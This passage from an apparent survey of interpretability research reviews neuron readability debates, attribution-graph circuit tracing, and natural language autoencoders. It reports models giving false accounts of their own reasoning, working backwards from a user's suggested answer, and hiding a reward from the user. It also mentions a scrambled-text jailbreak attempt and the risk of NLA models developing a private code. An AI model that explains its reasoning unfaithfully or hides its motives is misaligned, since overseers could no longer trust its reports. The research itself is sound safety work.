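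One reason may lie in how developers now build neurons. In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, the gate g and the value u, and multiplies them after bending the gate:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If g = −5 and u = 2, the activation is about −0.07, so the gate is nearly shut. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. Some sparse autoencoders have a similar design, in which one part determines whether a feature is on and another determines how strongly. Newer perceptrons therefore resemble some of the tools that researchers built to interpret older ones.

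Such a neuron can also be strongly negative. With g = 3 and u = −2, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron adds its activation times w, a fixed list of numbers, to the residual stream, so a positive activation pushes the stream along w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. A neuron pole is one of these two signs. If a neuron does one thing when positive and another when negative, someone who lumps the poles together may report that it has two unrelated jobs. Counting the poles separately makes neurons look cleaner, and this is justified because the poles have opposite effects on the model.

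### The cat-and-car neuron reread

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence was his own, since he had helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

He says he had looked hundreds of times at the grid of images that excite the neuron before he spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be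 so opaque after all*, a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not excite it.

These extra cases matter because a person who looks at any two pictures for long enough can usually find something they share, so a description fitted to cats and cars afterwards is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the description also picks out pool tables and excludes a dog with the wrong sort of face, because those predictions could have failed. Cammarata reports more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. According to Head Topics, his revision of 30 October makes a smaller claim about the famous neuron, which is that it does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. Under that claim, a reader who sees the neuron fire still doesn't know whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

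The 2020 paper also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Superposition requires that the feature be recovered, so if he is right, this circuit is not an example of it. He also knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

In a larger experiment, he retrained InceptionV1. He attributes its unreadable last layer to flaws in the network's architecture, which weak tools then made look worse. He kept the size and training data the same but made the kinds of improvements that later designers introduced for other reasons. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts,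 such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, because under superposition a shortage of neurons should have produced more arbitrary mixtures.

Other work on image networks gives less support to the view that single neurons are readable. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into features with a clearer meaning. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, single neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand than those from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Both networks are old, and Cammarata's claim about architecture might explain why their neurons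 are hard to interpret. If so, neurons are readable only in networks of a suitable design, and people would have to check each new design.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which new triggers branch off from a neuron's existing ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron appears to have two unrelated triggers, but someone who had watched it develop could explain each step.

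Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about how a single neuron's meanings are related. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so a researcher who knows one of the neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning resembles an earlier one in some respect, so knowing one gives the researcher a clue to the rest.

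*I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, reproduces Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. The Bengali turned out to fit as well. Other neurons respond to things that no language has a word for, such as the feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. So he advises against describing neurons with groups of nouns, and thinks they often seem polysemantic because the observer hasn't recognized what their inputs have in common.

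As with Othello-GPT's board, a neuron may look unreadable only because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. But if researchers treat every unexplained neuron as one they haven't studied hard enough, no neuron can count against the theory. The theory needs a test that a description can fail, such as predicting when the neuron will fire on text the describer has not seen.

### How many neurons are readable

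Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a publicly downloadable language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. Even if the last estimate is right, between 65,000 and 130,000 of those poles remain unexplained.

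GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project could interpret about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. That sample is large enough for the comparison, since the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.

The two figures measure different things, though. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from text that excited it, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other text. A neuron counted only if the predictions were close enough. The new figure counts neurons that have one main meaning, as judged by a researcher with far better AI tools. A neuron that responds only to Colorado, for example, could pass the second test but fail the first if it fired so unevenly that the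 word "Colorado" hardly predicted its strength on a given token. GPT-2 XL's neurons haven't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects some unknown mixture of better tools and an easier standard. Comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B also adds a change of model, and *I Can See Everything* rightly rejects that comparison.

Cammarata states many of these reservations himself. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks, how deep the layer is and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages in general, or to steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether that is one job or three is a matter of choice. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons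 were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He considered leaving out a single score but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it. He also suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this highly speculative.

### The replies

Some reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were calmer, and *I Can See Everything* quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited people worked at OpenAI but not on interpretability. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful but cautions that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about neurons and wrong about what that implies.

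Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He and Cammarata can both be right, because they want different levels of understanding from a neuron. Cammarata can explain how the meanings of the "iy" neuron came together, which is valuable to someone studying how networks learn. Someone who wants to find out what the model is processing at this moment needs to know whether the neuron is responding to "iy" or to "do it yourself", and its activation alone may not be enough to tell.

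He also worries about completeness. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A network with 1.6 million neurons has about 1.3 trillion pairs, and nobody can learn what a pair does by reading its two labels. Cammarata expects scale to help. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer constrains its neighbours, and thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than extracting a vague concept such as deception from it. Neither can yet cite a fully mapped language model, and even a full map might not rule out hidden behaviour.

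Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered the essay with a parable. IBTimes UK describes the parable as the sharpest scepticism the essay received. *I Can See Everything* reads him as slightly less pessimistic than before.

### Tests since the essay

Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small perceptrons, or experts. They described three ways neurons could have been hopeless to interpret: the neurons might play no identifiable part in the computation, respond to too many different things for a short description, or resist any description precise enough to predict them.

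To find out which activations matter, they kept only the strongest in each layer on each token and set the rest to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. So weak activations, where a neuron's meaning is usually hardest to state, seem to contribute little to ordinary prediction. But an average over ordinary text may hide large effects on rare tasks.

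They then grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons caused them and which they affected, rather than by whether the texts looked alike to a person. Most neurons had only one group, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One exception responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

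AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons by running experiments on them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy. If a neuron responded to Colorado, the description "the American West" would probably pass too, although it would be wrong about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its activations with ones simulated word by word from the description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could at best have repaired. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

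These descriptions go well beyond labels because they predict what will happen when someone replaces part of the model. Those predictions could have failed, but they mostly held. However, the evidence comes from the company that proposed the theory, and investors valued that company at $1.25 billion in February. The sparsity figures also come from a single model.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) soon repeated the sparsity test more widely, on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured what share of its neurons each model must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, this share fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number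 it must keep is about 20 times as large.

Both sides can cite this result. Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons at any moment, which fits the essay's argument, but explaining one prediction still means considering more neurons. Even at the low share that Tigges and colleagues found, their model keeps 320 neurons per layer for each token. With 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neurons for a single token. The study doesn't test whether each of those neurons has a clear meaning.

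On 23 November, Shone, who took part in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, published a different test of meaning. They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are as strange a mix as cats and cars, and an automatic description of them omits the name "John", but in both cases the neuron simply adds "John" to the residual stream.

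Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is evidence from outside Goodfire for the essay's general picture, but it doesn't test the 90% figure, because a neuron that added "John" on one occasion and "Tuesday" on another would pass their test but fail Cammarata's. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to that fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

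Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen for their meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also beaten dictionaries in Google DeepMind's test. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Using neurons requires no labels and no second network, so people can start reading them on the day training ends.

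### From neurons to a truth direction

Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, their contributions to the residual stream will still overlap. In Qwen3-32B, about 1.6 million neurons add to a residual stream of only 5,120 numbers, so their contributions can't all be perpendicular. The dispute is about what individual neurons mean, but a truth direction like the one Marks and Tegmark found lies in the residual stream, where many neurons may contribute to it.

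The arithmetic for connecting the two is simple. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and writes along wᵢ, and θ is the truth direction, then the neurons together change the reading by

a₁(w₁ · θ) + a₂(w₂ · θ) + a₃(w₃ · θ) + …

where each product in brackets measures how far the neuron's output points along the truth direction. Researchers can calculate every term in an open model. With good descriptions of the largest terms, they could say which recognisable considerations pushed a statement towards true or false, where a probe gives only the total. They would then have to explain why those neurons fired, which depends on attention and on neurons in earlier layers.

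## Tracing how a model computes an answer

Labels for a model's neurons and features do not explain an answer until someone works out which of them caused which. When a model names the capital of Texas, a feature for Texas may be active only because the prompt mentions Dallas, and may have no effect on the answer. Researchers can settle this by changing the feature and checking whether the answer changes. If they can assemble the results of such interventions into a circuit that correctly predicts the effects of further changes, they have the third grade of understanding.

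### Activation patching

Activation patching, a basic tool for tracing how a model computes an answer, copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Marks and Tegmark used it when they copied activations from a sentence about Toronto into one about Chicago. The two prompts should differ in only one respect, like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run shifts the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information the answer depends on.

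In another version, researchers scramble part of the prompt with random noise, which usually spoils the answer, and then restore the original activations one at a time:

recovery = P(answer after restoring one activation) − P(answer with the scrambled prompt)

Suppose the model normally gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. If scrambling lowers this to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.7, the restoration recovers 0.6 of the 0.8 lost, so most of the relevant information passes through that activation.

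Patching shows where information matters, but not what the model does with it. Researchers also have to choose what to swap or scramble, so they need some idea of what matters before they start. A 20-token prompt in a 60-layer model has 1,200 places to test, not counting combinations.

### From a prompt to a graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that maps many connections at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model then about five months old.

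The method begins with a replacement model, which replaces the original's perceptrons with more readable parts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, these parts were the 30 million features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to the dictionaries in the previous section. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. About 235 features were active per token.

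The imitation is imperfect, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features miss, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other. The combined model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what caused them.

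With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the first feature × strength of the connection

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.3, the total input is 2.9. An attribution graph draws each of these effects as an arrow, and the arrows connect the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

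Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and arrows in the graph that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. People then manually group features with related meanings.

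The finished graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

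Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

One route in the graph has two steps. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. These two groups of features then promote "Austin" together. Other arrows form a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

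When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that were not capitals. In the most informative test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

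Replacing the Texas features changed the answer, which would not have happened if they had been only a by-product. The experiment therefore shows, for this fact and this question only, that the model uses its representation of where Dallas is. Such use is the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Swapping in places that were not US states required a stronger intervention.

The method can also reveal a conclusion that the model never states. In one prompt, a pregnant woman had high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her upper abdomen, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits another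 diagnosis the model had represented, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. Someone using a probe would have had to think of pre-eclampsia and train the probe to detect it.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. The graph shows two main routes. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, with a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

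When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. Its estimate of the sum's size was intact, and the last digit was the 8 that comes from adding 9 to 9. Suppressing the final 9 instead gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given 92, so the account is good but not exact.

The features for 6 and 9 were also active in unexpected places, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume would have appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature active there with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. A label such as "citations" would have described some of the text that activates the feature, but not what the feature computes. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they mislabelled several addition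 features when they had only examples of text to work from.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was false: the graph for the longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training text.

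Written reasoning can mislead in the same way, because a reader could mistake made-up or backward reasoning for honest working. In one case, the model's written steps matched its internal ones. In another, it made up an answer without regard for the truth. In a third, it started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to intermediate values that would lead there.

### Names the model recognises

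A different circuit affects whether the model answers at all. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is used purely as a text predictor, it continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess about an invented person. As a trained assistant, it responds that it has no reliable record of him, but it answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the model is acting as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress this group, and the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model's response sometimes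 sounded uncertain.

The circuit can let the model answer a question because the name in it is familiar, even when the model lacks the information to answer correctly. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study, it said it could not name a paper. In the Karpathy case, several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

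People could therefore use these features to learn whether the model treats a subject as familiar, but not whether it has the fact. That might still be a useful warning, since a model that treats Karpathy as familiar but has stored none of his paper titles is likely to guess. The traced circuit is also incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activations.

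### What the graphs miss

The examples Lindsey and colleagues published are cases where their method succeeded. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A trained person could often spot the key steps in ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time for experiments. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

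Each graph explains one token of output. At one to two hours per token, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Researchers would not need to study every token, but they often can't tell in advance which ones matter, and models in 2026 may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

The graph does not explain attention, which is a major gap. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues had to find the "correct answer" features by hand. Kamath and colleagues later extended the method to show how attention uses these features.

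The error nodes can hide every step that matters in a computation. When someone used scrambled, oddly capitalised words to ask Claude for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal. The replacement model works worst on text unlike its training data, and people trying to misuse a model often write such text.

Graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive one can determine the answer. A false answer about Karpathy depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive, and the researchers found those features only because they could compare prompts about known and unknown people. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if this method revealed no problem, that would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

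### Wider use and less trust in the tool

Two months after the papers appeared, Anthropic released free software for building attribution graphs from popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. Outsiders can therefore check the method on models whose parameters are public, but not on Claude. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits do not use a replacement model.

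*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a new reason to doubt cross-layer transcoders. It tested them on a toy model whose true computation was known, and found that they could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gave the same result. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this, because a feature that writes directly to every later layer can make the intermediate features unnecessary. In real language models, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

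This casts more doubt on the shortcut in the Dallas prompt than on the two-step route. A direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be a real shortcut or a longer chain that the transcoder has compressed. The step through Texas has independent support, because swapping it changed the original model's answer.

### Agents that invent buttons

Circuits are harder to find in agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when it had to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

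Before the model had written anything, a linear probe could often predict that it would invent an action. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

Attempts to find and adjust the responsible parts did much worse. Adjusting the best combination of attention heads and perceptrons corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, with a recovery of up to 0.36 compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. It did not show which property of the list caused the model to invent actions. When the researchers scrambled the list, the model could often still find a valid action from its record of earlier steps.

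Constructing a matched pair of prompts was also hard, though it is easy in the Eiffel Tower example. Removing the correct action from the list made the model invent an action only 38% of the time. After that, the two runs visited different pages and were no longer comparable. Aghzal and colleagues could use their reading to correct most of the errors but could not explain them, and the correction became much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Their evidence comes from one small model and one kind of mistake, so larger agents may behave differently.

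### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may have rivals that pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

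(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both formulas give the same result for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. When a and b are both 1, both brackets are true in the first formula and false in the second. Someone who could read a network's intermediate steps should be able to tell which formula it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first looked for circuits that could perform the whole task alone, and found many that made no errors. Each of these circuits had several valid interpretations.

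They then started with candidate algorithms and looked for their steps in the network, using a test called interchange intervention. Researchers take the internal state that supposedly holds one step of an algorithm, copy it from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's score is the share of swaps with the predicted outcome. The California swap follows the same logic. Two different algorithms had perfect scores on the same network, and each could be matched to several places in it.

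This test needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, and researchers usually allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the test can become meaningless without such a restriction, by proving that under fairly weak assumptions any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, run the algorithm itself and choose an activation that produces the required output. The network then contributes almost nothing to the explanation, because the algorithm is in the map.

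They demonstrated this on a task in which a model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and must continue it with "Mary". When the map was flexible, language models with random parameters scored 100%, although they had learned nothing. The reporter that assigns "diamond" to whatever makes its teacher's answers true has the same fault.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result but assumes that the network stores information linearly, which is sometimes false, as it was for the black and white discs in Othello-GPT. More flexible maps would capture such cases, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. They found that as a model's training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect score. The simplicity of the map may therefore be better evidence of what a network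 has learned than the score alone.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues offer several replies to their own result. One is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the model will do and lets people change it, even if another explanation would serve equally well. Another is to demand more of an explanation before accepting it, and a third is to check it against several criteria. Williams and colleagues' point about different levels of explanation does not remove the conflict, because the rival explanations here address the same behaviour at the same level.

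The tiny networks may make the problem look worse than it is. The exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to test an explanation. Researchers can test a circuit for a language model with thousands of prompts and interventions, and each correct prediction may rule out some rival explanations. No one knows how many would remain.

How much it matters whether only one circuit can produce an answer depends on the level of understanding people want. A doctor who uses the model's suggestion for the pregnant woman may need only a circuit that predicts how the suggestion changes when the symptoms change. Someone who wants to rule out deception needs more, because even after they find an honest circuit that can produce the answer, another circuit might be able to produce it too.

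## Turning internal activity into words

Attribution graphs take hours of expert work to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that give results in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses trained language models to describe an activation in sentences. The Jacobian lens calculates which words an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. People can read either result in seconds, but they still have to check whether it is true.

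### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain how they work in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, and the activation is inserted into the prompt where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer then produces a few short passages. The reconstructor receives only this text and has to reproduce the original activation.

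Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't grade the text directly. They grade the round trip instead:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to the same length, so that only its direction matters.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

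The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes text like the third more likely and text like the first less likely. The reconstructor also learns to recover activations more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

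Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − error / variance

The variance is the error from always guessing the average activation. With an error of 0.3 and a variance of 1, the score is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. The warm start typically led to a score of 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score is calculated by comparing lists of numbers, without checking any claims. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

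### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". An NLA description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as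 one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The result shows that the text can be converted into a change that affects what the model writes. But the edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have encouraged the model to say "mouse" without altering a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description and applied the difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

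Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the edit works like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. On that reading, the internal state influences the choice, but it might be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output rather than a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

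Each of these experiments also tests only part of a description. The description that mentioned the rabbit also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A successful edit to the rabbit does not test whether the part about the jacket is accurate.

### Why the text can be wrong

The white jacket is an example of confabulation, a fluent explanation that contains false claims about what the model is processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how often this happens by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged each one.

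False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Most were related to the passage's subject. For instance, the NLA's explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring word positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and give little weight to single details.

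These checks cover only claims about the input. People are more interested in claims about the model's own processing, such as a claim that it has noticed an error, but there is no text to check those against. The rules of thumb may also work for these claims, but nobody has shown that they do.

The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. If the reconstructor has learned to turn any mention of a Joseon king into an activation typical of Korean court records, a false claim that the passage names such a king will help the reconstruction because it points to the right subject. The warm start may add to the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for it without seeing any activations and was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about", so the verbalizer began by imitating plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge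 that this introduces unknown biases.

The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

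### Picking out an activation without describing it correctly

A description can pick out one activation among many and still be wrong about it. For example, "the man in the red hat" may lead a listener to the right person in a crowd even if the hat is orange. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether NLA explanations have this weakness, using the reconstructor of one publicly released NLA to evaluate them.

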